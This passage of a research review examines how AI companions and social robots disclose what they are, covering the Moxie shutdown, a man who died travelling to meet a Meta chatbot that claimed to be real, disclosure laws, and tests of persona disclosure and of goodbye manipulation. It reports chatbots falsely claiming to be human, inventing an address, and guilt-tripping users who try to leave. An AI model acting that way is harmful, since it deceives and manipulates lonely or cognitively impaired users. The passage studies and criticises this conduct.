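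In December 2024, an investor pulled out and the company announced that it was closing. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told families that:

- Moxie would probably stop working within days, though the company did not know the date
- it could not work without the company's servers
- there would be no refunds, repairs or support staff, though if someone bought the company it would try to prioritise refunds for recent purchases
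- the terms of service allowed Embodied to end the service without notice, so this warning was "a courtesy".

Embodied supplied a letter to help parents explain this to their children, but it came from the fictional Global Robotics Laboratory, a strange source for news of a real business failure. In a video described in CCCB Lab's *Technogrief*, one father instead told his daughter that the company had run out of money, that somebody might buy it and make Moxie work again, and that for now she should play with Moxie as much as she could. His explanation was short and accurate, and it gave her something to do.

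The robot itself gave less reliable information about the shutdown. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes an owner named Heather asking Moxie whether to keep it on her shelf after the company turned it off. Moxie said yes, because "that way we can keep chatting", although it couldn't chat without the company's servers. When she said "I love you", it answered "I love you too" and invited her to share a memory before they said goodbye. An adult can probably enjoy this as a sad scene, but a six-year-old might believe Moxie and wait by the shelf for it to speak.

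The robots in fact kept working for several weeks, and the statement that they could not run without Embodied's servers also proved wrong. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* offered free software that let a family run Moxie from a home computer. Owners had to install an update before the servers shut down, then set up the software themselves. The company referred them to an online forum and a TikTok video for help. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* reports that the servers closed on 30 January 2025 and that many owners may have missed the update or been unable to finish the set-up. Owners who completed it kept features such as reading activities and daily missions.

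Yang and colleagues call OpenMoxie "damage control" that shifted Embodied's crisis onto families. This is somewhat harsh, because the alternative at that point was a robot that did nothing. The better criticism is that Embodied acted so late. If a home version was possible in January, the company could have prepared one while it still had money and staff, and some children would not have had to say a final goodbye to a robot that could keep working.

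Nobody knows how many children were badly upset, or for how long. The evidence is largely social media videos, and parents are more likely to film a sobbing child than one who isn't upset. Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute compilation of distressed children and asked who was responsible. They most often named the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly split on whether the service should have to continue. The study measured public opinion immediately after watching children cry, and provides very little evidence about the families.

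In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) analysed what Moxie's maker announced and how owners reacted online. They point out that companies carefully design how a child first meets a robot but give much less thought to how the two part. In Moxie's case, parents had to handle the emotional and technical work of the parting.

AI companions can end just as suddenly. *“Death” of a Chatbot*, a 2026 study of online communities, found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for its users. It also found that people who ended the relationship themselves reached more closure, while those who thought a change could be reversed kept trying to fix their companion. This complicates the usual advice to offer hope of a reunion. Pepper's participants had a realistic offer and a contact to call, whereas Moxie's owners could only hope for a buyer, which could keep a child waiting for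 months.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that a shutdown lacks the features that often soften a human loss, such as a preceding illness or a gradual reduction in contact. The paper goes too far in calling commercial shutdowns "clear empirical proof" that forced separation causes severe physiological disruption. Users' accounts of grief are good evidence that some of these users suffer, but they do not measure physiology or show how common the suffering is.

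A good ending also has to deal with the personal data the robot has stored. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) recommends that designers plan both to delete or archive this data and to support users who have become attached. These aims can conflict. Embodied promised to delete children's data if the company dissolved, which protects their privacy, but a child may not feel that Moxie has come back if it can no longer call her by name.

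Clinics and care homes face the same commercial risk. Six Degrees of Robotics reports that Aldebaran, the maker of NAO and Pepper, has also collapsed. If a robot's manufacturer fails, a research team may lose the robot before the careful farewell it planned.

### Why short trials say little about dependence

Most of the dementia studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed lasted between four and twelve weeks, and participants spent little of that time with the robots. Van Maris's participants spent a total of about an hour with Pepper. In the large Australian trial of PARO, residents who attended every session had seven and a half hours with it over ten weeks. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening could exceed that in a week or two.

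The schedule also prevents one of the main harms that researchers would need to look for, because a robot can hardly crowd out a resident's friends if a researcher takes it away after 15 minutes. Low dependence in such a trial may show that limited access is safe, but it does not show what would happen if the person could have the robot all day. The Swedish study with the missing dog was among the longest in the review, at up to nine months. One case cannot establish that a study's length matters, but it is what one would expect if strong bonds take months to form.

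Small samples add to the uncertainty. If nobody in a group of 14 became dependent, the true rate among similar people could still plausibly be as high as 19%. A much lower rate would still matter for a product with a million users. Averages can also hide the few people at risk, as they nearly did with the two participants who were highly attached to Pepper.

Some chatbot trials measure dependence directly, but most teams in the robot studies stopped collecting data at about the time the robot left, when dependence would have become easiest to see. Researchers would learn more by contacting participants again a month later and asking what they now did with the time they used to spend with the robot.

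## What AI companions should say about what they are

A trial team can phone participants a month after the robot has gone. People who use an AI companion at home have no such team, and usually nobody with them who can explain what they are talking to, so the companion has to explain this itself.

### What carries over from the trials

Most robot trials had safeguards that limited what could go wrong. A facilitator was usually in the room, sessions were short, researchers often screened out people who might react badly, and many teams had to show a committee their plan. AI companions normally have none of these safeguards. Someone can talk to one alone, at any hour and for as long as they like, and the company that sells it may earn more if they do. The carer who said that the robot cat was waiting may have wanted an easier morning, but she didn't earn more when someone spent longer with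 it. Sharkey and Sharkey report a warning by the robotics researcher Matthias Scheutz that a company could exploit people's one-sided bonds with robots to sell them things.

These differences weaken the case for going along with a user's mistake. Wang and colleagues suggested that facilitators might do so, but they had in mind someone who could watch the resident and change course. A companion that has only the user's words cannot see what she is doing, such as putting her coat on.

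An AI companion's ability to talk makes a bigger difference. PARO can squeal and move its tail, but it cannot claim to be a real seal. In the dementia studies, people told most of the outright falsehoods, and the robots that talked mostly used scripts that somebody could check. An AI companion can say that it is alive and argue the point. The Swedish resident Dora noticed that her robot cat's ears felt like plastic and eventually worked out the truth. A user who notices something odd about a chatbot may ask the chatbot about it and get a fluent, false explanation.

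The trials' findings about people are more likely to carry over. An explanation mainly changes the beliefs it addresses, a belief can change within a session, and affection for a robot is poor evidence of what someone believes about it. But these findings come mainly from residents with dementia and Dutch schoolchildren, while most users of AI companions already know they are talking to software. A disclosure rule for all users has to protect the minority who are confused without spoiling the product for the rest.

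### The man who went to meet a chatbot

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York. The friend was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot made by Meta, though his family discovered this only later. Harrison Dupré's *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot* reports that he was a former chef who had had cognitive difficulties since a stroke at 68. The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot* adds that he had recently got lost on a walk, and that his packing alarmed his wife.

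Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes romantic chats on Facebook Messenger in which a chatbot repeatedly told a man that it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. One message read, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" He fell near a car park while hurrying through the dark to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

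Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to claim to be real, as this one did. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

One death does not show how often such things happen. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls the death "a direct consequence" of the system's outputs. This is too strong, since he could have fallen on any trip. But he made this trip because the chatbot had told him a woman was waiting for him, and he believed it. According to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*, his daughter Julie could understand a company trying to hold someone's attention to sell them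 something, but she called the invitation to visit "insane".

### Disclose at the start

Before the first conversation, a companion should tell the user that it is an AI, who runs it and what it cannot do. The team that tested Telenoid, a humanoid robot through which a person speaks, came closest to this by telling people with severe dementia more than once that somebody would be speaking through it. A companion for older people might say, "I'm a computer program, not a person. I can chat with you, but I can't call a doctor if you're ill." The second sentence matters because someone who lives alone might otherwise rely on the companion in an emergency. If the company's staff can read the conversations, the companion should tell the user that too.

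Most users will find an opening notice unnecessary because they chose the app knowing what it was, but it takes only a few seconds to read. A more serious problem is that it may achieve very little. Wongbandue's chat had one, but it was unlikely to outweigh a string of affectionate messages that contradicted it. The person who uses the product also has to receive the notice. If a man sets up a voice device for his mother and taps "agree" on his own phone, she hasn't been told anything, so the device should read the notice aloud when she first uses it.

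### Answer a sincere question truthfully, even in role play

If a user sincerely asks whether an AI companion is human, it should say no. In the dementia studies, some carers said plainly what the robot was, some changed the subject, and one gave a resident true replies that left her thinking the robot cat was a real animal. A resident who mistakes a purring robot for a cat has partly misled herself, but someone who asks what it is and gets a false answer has been misled only by that answer.

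Many users want fiction, though. Someone writing a wartime romance with a companion does not want the soldier to say he is a language model when the heroine asks whether he is really there. The rule therefore covers only sincere questions, and the companion has to judge which questions are sincere. Possible signs are that the user has stepped outside the plot, has repeated the question after an answer in character, or is about to do something in the real world, such as buy a train ticket.

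The same words can be sincere from one person and playful from another. Santa Clara University gives the example of two 85-year-olds who ask an AI assistant when their mother is coming to visit. Sam has dementia and does not know that his mother is dead. Sally knows that hers is dead, and asks as a joke or to see what the assistant will do. A lie might comfort Sam but would be absurd for Sally. A truthful answer about whether the companion is human suits both kinds of user, so a wrong guess about which kind is asking does less damage.

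When a companion cannot tell whether a user is sincerely asking if it is human, it should answer truthfully in one sentence and offer to continue the story. This may briefly spoil a scene, but a false yes can send someone to the station to meet a person who doesn't exist. If a companion interrupts too often, though, some users will switch to an app that never breaks character and may be less careful in other ways. An adult should also be able to ask in advance for a character who insists on being human within the story. The companion should still answer truthfully if the user later asks plainly in earnest, because they may have forgotten setting up the game.

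### Repeat the disclosure when belief changes

Of the practices used in the trials, process consent is the best model for repeating disclosure. The facilitator explains the robot again at each session, which suits people whose beliefs about it change from day to day.

The strongest objection is that repeated disclosure can hurt people. Some Swedish care workers thought constant explanations would be unworkable or even cruel, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminders could make some lonely chatbot users feel worse. But a companion can introduce itself to a user without correcting her. If it begins each conversation with "Hello Ruth, it's Robin, your computer companion," it doesn't contradict anything she has said. It would then need to say again that it is a computer only if she asked or seemed confused.

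The New York legislator Alex Bores gives a different reason for repeating disclosures in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argues that people who know something is an AI may still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. The robot trials offer little support for this, since explanations often changed beliefs without clearly reducing closeness. They better support repeating a disclosure to someone who has forgotten it or no longer believes it.

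The timing of a companion's reminders that it is a computer should depend on why they are needed. A reminder every three hours comes too late for a woman who chats for 20 minutes after each meal and forgets in between. A reminder in the greeting would reach her each time, but the companion would need some way to identify users like her. It could try to detect memory problems from her conversation, but then a company would be guessing about her health. Letting her or her family choose the setting would be less intrusive, though families do not always know there is a problem. A greeting that includes the word "computer" is short enough for a voice companion to use with everyone.

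### Claim no human body, past or needs

For this norm, the robot studies mostly show what to avoid. The robot in the bullying interviews told children that it spent a lot of time talking with kids, Ryan said it was hungry, and Robovie protested that it was scared of the closet. Richardson and Coeckelbergh advised DREAM against lines like Robovie's when they put pressure on a child. Big sis Billie claimed to have a face that could blush and an apartment with an address. Each of these claims can mislead someone who would never think to ask whether the speaker is human.

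Many users also enjoy invented details. Some design a character with a childhood in Lisbon and a bad temper, and would find it tiresome if the companion kept disowning these traits. Whether a fiction is deceptive should depend on who started it and whether the user could act on it as if it were true. An adult who invents the Lisbon childhood has not been misled by it. But a companion that gives a lonely user an invented street address is deceiving her, even if the conversation began as a romance, because she could try to go there.

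The rule against AI companions inventing needs should be stricter than the rule against inventing a past, because users can feel obliged to meet those needs. A woman who thinks her companion grew up in Portugal has made a harmless mistake, but if she thinks it gets lonely when she visits her sister, she may stay at home. Companions can usually be friendly without inventing either. For example, "You told me your sister makes good soup" is warm, and it is true if the system has stored the remark.

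### Telling a relative is not telling the user

DREAM told parents about the hidden operator and used this to help justify not telling the children. Dementia trials often gave the full explanation to a relative who signed the consent form. That relative can protect the person with dementia in other ways, but informing the relative does not correct any false belief the person has about the robot.

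Some users cannot understand the explanation or will forget it within minutes, and a daughter who knows her mother well may reasonably ask a company not to upset her. Telling a relative can also help more than giving the user another notice. If Wongbandue's wife had known that his friend was a chatbot, she might have found a better way to stop him from leaving. Relatives should therefore be informed too, if the user agrees or cannot decide. The user should still be told, because an explanation that one person cannot understand may be clear to another with the same diagnosis. The companion can try a short explanation and see whether the user follows it. If she asks it a direct question, it should answer her even if her daughter already knows the answer.

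### When a person with dementia asks, "Is that you, Anna?"

Suppose Ruth, the resident in the imaginary PARO trial, has a voice companion in her room. One evening, it reminds her in a woman's voice to drink some water, and Ruth, who has a daughter named Anna, asks, "Is that you, Anna?"

The companion could say yes. Ruth would probably be pleased, and Santa Clara University's guidance allows a carebot to deceive someone in Sam's position as a last resort, if the question matters little to his care and the truth would distress him. But Sam asks about his mother, whereas Ruth asks who is speaking to her. If she thinks it is Anna, she may tell the companion things she would tell only her daughter. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that an older person who takes a robot for a friend might confide in it or follow unsuitable advice, and Ruth would have even more reason to trust her daughter than a friend.

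The companion would also have to keep up the lie. Ruth may ask why Anna is not coming in to sit down, or be cross with the real Anna the next day for forgetting what they discussed. A husband who tells his wife a small lie to calm her can see how she responds and try to fix any problem it causes, but a company that programs its companion to say yes has made the same choice for every user, including those whose daughters have died.

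A blunt correction, such as "No. I am an AI. Your daughter is not here", avoids all this, but it doesn't address why Ruth asked. If she asks ten times in an evening, she will hear ten times that her daughter is absent. The companion also may not know whether Anna is down the corridor.

A better answer would briefly tell the truth first, then keep the conversation about Ruth: "No, I'm not Anna. I'm Robin, the computer in your room. Are you thinking about her?" If Ruth says she misses Anna, the companion could offer to call her, if it can place calls, or ask what the two of them like to do together.

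If the reply skipped the first sentence and said only, "Tell me about Anna," Ruth would probably take it as a strange remark from her daughter and carry on talking to her. Redirection of this kind works well for Sam, and Dresser ranks it among the mildest responses. It works less well for Ruth because she is mistaken about who is speaking, and changing the subject keeps that mistake going.

The truthful answer may still upset Ruth, and none of the dementia trials compared replies like these. If she calls the companion Anna again a minute later, it doesn't need to argue, as long as it never speaks as Anna. If she keeps asking and becomes distressed each time, then rather than have it lie, her carers could choose a voice that sounds less like her daughter's, switch the device off in the evenings or take it away.

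### What the law requires

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, but the timing and exceptions vary. The laws contain much less about what a chatbot may claim after the notice appears.

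New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Its notice requirement is in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has the strictest rule for adults. The governor signed it in March, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

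Two further laws protect children: California's Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) and New York's *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required disclosure since August 2026.

| Rule | When users must be told | Claims to be human |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | At the start, though not more than once a day, and every three hours | No specific rule |
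| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled | No specific rule |
| Washington, from January 2027 | At the start and every three hours (every hour for minors) | Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent them, including when a user asks |
| California, Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Children: periodically during long conversations | Reasonable measures to prevent them, and claims to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
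| New York, 2026 law, from January 2027 | No new notice | Minors: no suggestion that it is human, alive or feels human emotions |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | No specific rule |

New York's original law suits a healthy adult who talks for hours better than someone with memory loss. If Ruth has a short conversation after breakfast, lunch and supper, the law requires only one notice, in the morning, and she never gets the three-hour reminder. The notice may be spoken or written, so a voice device could comply by speaking it to her. Telling the son who bought the device is not enough, because the notice must go to the user, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines the user as the person who uses the companion.

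The same section defines an AI companion narrowly, as a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. The definition excludes products designed and marketed primarily for research, technical help or greater efficiency. A general-purpose chatbot that never asks how someone feels may therefore fall outside the law, even if a lonely man talks to it every night. California's definition is broader because it is based on what a system can do.

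But California requires notice only when a reasonable person would be misled. A cartoon robot with a mechanical voice might mislead only people with dementia, and its operator would then owe them no notice. The European rule has a similar gap, because companies need not inform people when the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". One of the Act's recitals adds that companies should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is intended for them. This should help residents whose care home buys a companion designed for dementia care, but it offers less to those who use an ordinary chatbot.

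Unlike these two tests, the British principle that a robot's machine nature should be transparent puts vulnerable users first. But it has no legal force, and Sharkey and Sharkey find it too vague about what counts as deception and who is responsible. It also does not specify how transparent a machine has to be, or to whom.

Washington's law comes closest to the norm on sincere questions. It also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbot output that conflicts with the notice, which should cover talk of blushing. The law has no exception for fiction, so an operator who reads it strictly might stop adults from writing a romance with a human character. The phrase "reasonable measures" may leave room for such stories, but operators will not know until a court or the state's attorney general interprets it.

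Washington also restricts AI companions from simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor wants to leave. DREAM's ethicists gave similar advice about a robot that pleads with a child. Adults don't get this protection, although a lonely adult could find the plea just as hard to refuse.

New York's new law for minors goes further than any of these norms. It bars a companion from suggesting that it is a "fictional individual or character" who is human, which seems to rule out playing Juliet with a 16-year-old studying the play. The restrictions also apply to adults until the operator has checked their age. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum points out in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour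 begins.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's new law takes effect in January 2027 and repeals the earlier provisions for minors, but most of its own duties don't begin until July. For those six months, California appears to impose no specific duty to tell children that a companion is an AI, although the general notice rule still applies.

None of these laws applied to Wongbandue. He lived in New Jersey, which was not among the twelve states, and he died before any of the laws took effect. A rule requiring only an opening notice would probably have changed little, because his chat already had one. Regular reminders might have helped, but he would have had to believe them over a companion that kept saying it was real. Washington's ban on claiming to be human would have covered those messages, but it might not stop a chatbot from inviting someone to an address,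 so the norm against inventing a body and a home is also needed.

### What developers require of their own models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is stricter than most of these laws. It rules out even white lies, so Claude should not tell Ruth that it is Anna, though role play that a user has set up does not count as lying. Companies that build on Claude may give it another name and personality, but it should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. This rule is almost the same as the norm on sincere questions, and it requires the same hard judgement about when a question is sincere.

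OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, also makes honesty the default and directs models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance at the expense of people's relationships. Both documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, and whether the models do so has to be tested. They apply only to these two companies' models. The maker of a companion app can choose a different model, and Meta's guidelines show that a large developer may write the opposite rule.

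### Whether a companion should deny having feelings

Van Straten and colleagues had an experimenter tell children that NAO "doesn't feel anything". This was a safe claim about a robot that delivered fixed lines under remote control, but the mental states of advanced AI systems are disputed. Some researchers think a language model could not be conscious however well it talks, while others think present or near-future systems might be, and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

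OpenAI's Model Spec directs models not to make confident claims about whether they are conscious, and to acknowledge the debate if a user presses them. In its constitution, Anthropic says it could train Claude to confidently deny having morally relevant interests, but that the evidence does not support such confidence.

New York's law for minors treats it as settled that AI companions are not sentient, and prohibits deceiving children about their "mechanical and non-sentient nature." If a 15-year-old asks whether a companion is conscious, "nobody knows for sure" might be an honest answer and still break this law. California's Adam's Law is easier to reconcile with doubt because it targets claims to be sentient, and saying that the question is open is not such a claim.

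The legislators reasonably worry that a company could exploit the uncertainty by having its companion wonder aloud whether it loves a user who is about to cancel. Such a remark could be literally defensible and still manipulate the user. Companions should therefore discuss whether they have feelings only when a user asks, and give the same answer whether or not the user is about to leave. They should add that their own warm words are poor evidence of feeling, since a model trained on human writing would produce such words whether or not it felt anything.

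A companion can leave open whether it is conscious and still plainly deny false claims about its body, its past and what it does between conversations. A chatbot has no face that blushes and did not grow up in Lisbon. An ordinary chatbot also does no processing for users between conversations unless the company has set it a task, so it has not been missing them all week.

If an adult asks, a fair answer might be, "I'm an AI. People disagree about whether systems like me could feel anything, so please don't assume that I love you because I say kind things." This would be too much for a six-year-old or for Ruth, who mostly need to know that they are talking to a computer and that nobody will be hurt if they stop. Nobody can prove that stopping hurts no one, but "You can stop whenever you like" gives the same reassurance without taking a position on whether AI can feel.

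The robot trials cannot show how well a hedged answer would work. Van Straten's team tested flat denials, which greatly reduced children's belief that NAO could think and feel. An honest "perhaps" would probably change beliefs less, and some people might notice only the part they hoped to hear.

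## How to test AI companions for false belief, refusal and dependence

A developer can easily test whether a companion discloses that it is an AI by asking it several thousand times and counting the answers. Learning how users interpret those answers requires asking users, which is slower and raises its own ethical problems. Most published tests cover only the model's answers.

Passing a test of this kind does not show that users understand. Diep (2025) makes the same distinction in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*: "Producing a cue and changing a user's judgment are distinct outcomes." Wongbandue's chat carried an accurate notice, but he still believed a woman was waiting for him. A model can also fail the test without misleading anyone, for instance when an adult has asked for a character who insists on being human.

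### Whether models admit to being AI under a persona

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether models answer sincere questions truthfully. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, put 20 versions of questions such as "Are you a human?" to six text models. They asked each version ten times under each of 35 sets of background instructions, which gave 7,000 answers per model. GPT-4o graded the answers and counted vague replies, such as "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything", as failures. This standard is strict but suits companions, because a confused user needs a plain answer.

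When the instructions described a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the instructions described a character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models. When they also told the model never to say it was an AI, every text model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Even with the added sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked", the rate stayed below 25%.

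*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested three commercial models that had been told to keep up a human persona. The researchers asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

Companion apps usually give the model a character, so testing the model alone is weak evidence of how the product behaves. Testers need to use the app's own instructions and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The models in these studies are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better or worse.

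Diep asked 16 open-weight models less direct questions, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?", and collected 19,200 answers. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When instructed to act as a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or business owner, they did so in 36%. Some falsely described attending medical school.

Diep also found that telling the "neurosurgeon" models to answer honestly about their true nature raised the disclosure rate from 23% to 67%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26%. Companies should therefore name the subject on which they want honesty. They should also check the models' answers, because even with the specific instruction, a third didn't disclose that the model was an AI.

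Gausen and colleagues tested single questions in English. *RealityTest* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses questions written by ordinary people, in several languages and in text and speech. This is an improvement, but someone with dementia, instead of asking about AI, may ask "Is that you, Anna?" or whether the companion has eaten. A test for dementia care should include such questions.

### How companions respond to affection and goodbyes

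In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested how general-purpose models reply to people who treat them as companions. They studied 53 Reddit posts about bonds with chatbots, then had language models write 368 messages illustrating 31 behaviours, such as giving the chatbot a name or preferring it to people. Four models answered each message once. Another model, Qwen-3, rated the replies for traits that encourage companionship, such as flattery and claims to human qualities, and for traits that set boundaries, such as suggesting the person talk to a friend or a professional.

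All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least. Kaffee and colleagues worry that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable, but their results differ by model. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users described romance or friendship, yet set few boundaries when they described loneliness or grief. OpenAI's o3-mini set more in those cases.

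The scores measure conversational style, and nobody has shown that they predict harm. Follow-up questions can count as trying to retain the user, so a companion that gently asked Ruth about her daughter might score badly. The original test also used one answer per message and one AI judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the measures with three AI judges, and all three ratings differed from one another in only about 1.6% of cases. This makes the ratings look more stable, but the three models can still make the same mistake.

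Bonds also develop over many messages. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a simulated user grows more dependent during the conversation. At first it asks "What should I do?" rather than "What are my options?", later it asks for confirmation that relying on the chatbot is reasonable, and finally it is reluctant to seek help elsewhere. A control version avoids these steps. The benchmark can test whether a model goes along with growing reliance, but it can't measure whether that reliance harms friendships, because the user is simulated.

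For refusal, the best evidence comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They audited six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies per app. The share that used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure was:

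- PolyBuzz, 59%
- Talkie, 57%
- Replika, 31%
- Character.ai, 26.5%
- Chai, 13.5%
- Flourish, a wellbeing app, 0%.

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The paper's abstract calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real", but that word fits the apps better than the users. The result for Flourish shows that an app can let people leave politely.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received a plain farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing" and 42 seconds after "Please don't leave, I need you!" That last plea would break the rule DREAM's ethicists gave its robot against expressing distress to influence a child. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which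 people had replied to a manipulative message. About three-quarters of these people had repeated that they wanted to leave, so longer use is clearly poor evidence that people are willing to stay.

A test based on goodbyes covers only some refusals. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real conversations, so most people seem to leave without one. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 people about relationships they had with companions when they were 18 to 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. The sample is too small to show how often companions resist a break-up, but real users can explain what they meant by a message, which an audit with simulated users cannot establish.

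### What the randomised studies measured

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. One questionnaire measured emotional dependence, including distress at separation from the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5.

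Fang and colleagues first reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, at least with moderate use, but in their revised abstract they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Heavy use may cause dependence, or people who are becoming dependent may use the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study's minimum.

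Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 signed up for short conversations every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 had a single session. The team adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal, and randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of this adjustment.

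People who used the warmer versions agreed more strongly, by about six points out of 100, that they felt sad when the week's conversations ended. They also became more likely to want AI companionship in future. The warmer versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Forty-four per cent accepted, although it took extra time without extra pay.

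The goodbye measure records what people did, but it does not isolate dependence. Some people say goodbye out of politeness, and many who had the coldest version also said it. Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they liked the AI less over time but felt sadder about stopping. Small changes in both were enough to qualify, so this is an early warning, not a diagnosis. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people's bonds with chatbots can matter to them but that the studies had not shown true attachment or a distinct addiction.

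Kirk and colleagues came closest to measuring belief. After a month, people with the warmer versions were about five points out of 100 more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious or have feelings. The group that had only one session showed no clear effect, which suggests that a short test could miss a change in belief. The team measured these beliefs only at the end. Whether AI could be conscious is also disputed, so a question with a definite answer, such as "Could it come to your house?", would identify a false belief more clearly.

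| Study | What it tested | Dependence | Users' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues | Answers from six text models, two of them also by voice | No | No |
| Kaffee and colleagues | Replies from four models | No | No |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Six apps, then how long people stayed | No, only staying after a goodbye | No |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Yes, by questionnaire | Only impressions, such as whether the AI shared their emotions |
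| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 adults, one session or four weeks | Yes, by questionnaire and the goodbye | Yes, about AI consciousness, at the end |

None of these studies set out to recruit people with dementia or autistic people. Samples of thousands of adults probably include some autistic people, but the main results do not separate them. Kaffee and colleagues included messages in which the user mentions being neurodivergent. These messages test how a model replies to that information, but they do not measure how an autistic person reacts to the reply. In the MIT and OpenAI study, older participants were slightly more likely to become dependent, but the average age was 40.

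A more recent trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), assigned 1,400 American adults to one of three styles of AI or to a comparison group without AI. The AI groups had 12 advice sessions over three weeks. The trial measured whether people came to prefer AI to humans for personal advice. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through less interaction with other people. This does not by itself show that companions cause the difference.

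The evidence on loneliness is mixed. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, loneliness fell slightly faster among students given an AI wellbeing tool than among those not given one. Fortune (2026) describes another large experiment in which people ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family. The products and users differed, so both results could be right.

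In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the 14-day group, and the difference was still there two weeks after people could use AI again. This is a good design for studying what happens when people stop using AI, but most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. They also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which would probably exclude the most dependent users of a companion.

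### A protocol drawn from the robot trials

Suppose a group of care homes wants to test Robin, the imaginary voice companion in Ruth's room, over 12 weeks. The robot trials suggest what the researchers should record, partly through what many of those trials left out.

The first thing to report is how the device is introduced, which few of the dementia studies described. Researchers testing Robin should publish every word that staff and the device say at the start, along with the model's background instructions. They should also record what staff say later, since a carer who says "Robin has missed you" changes what the person has been told about Robin.

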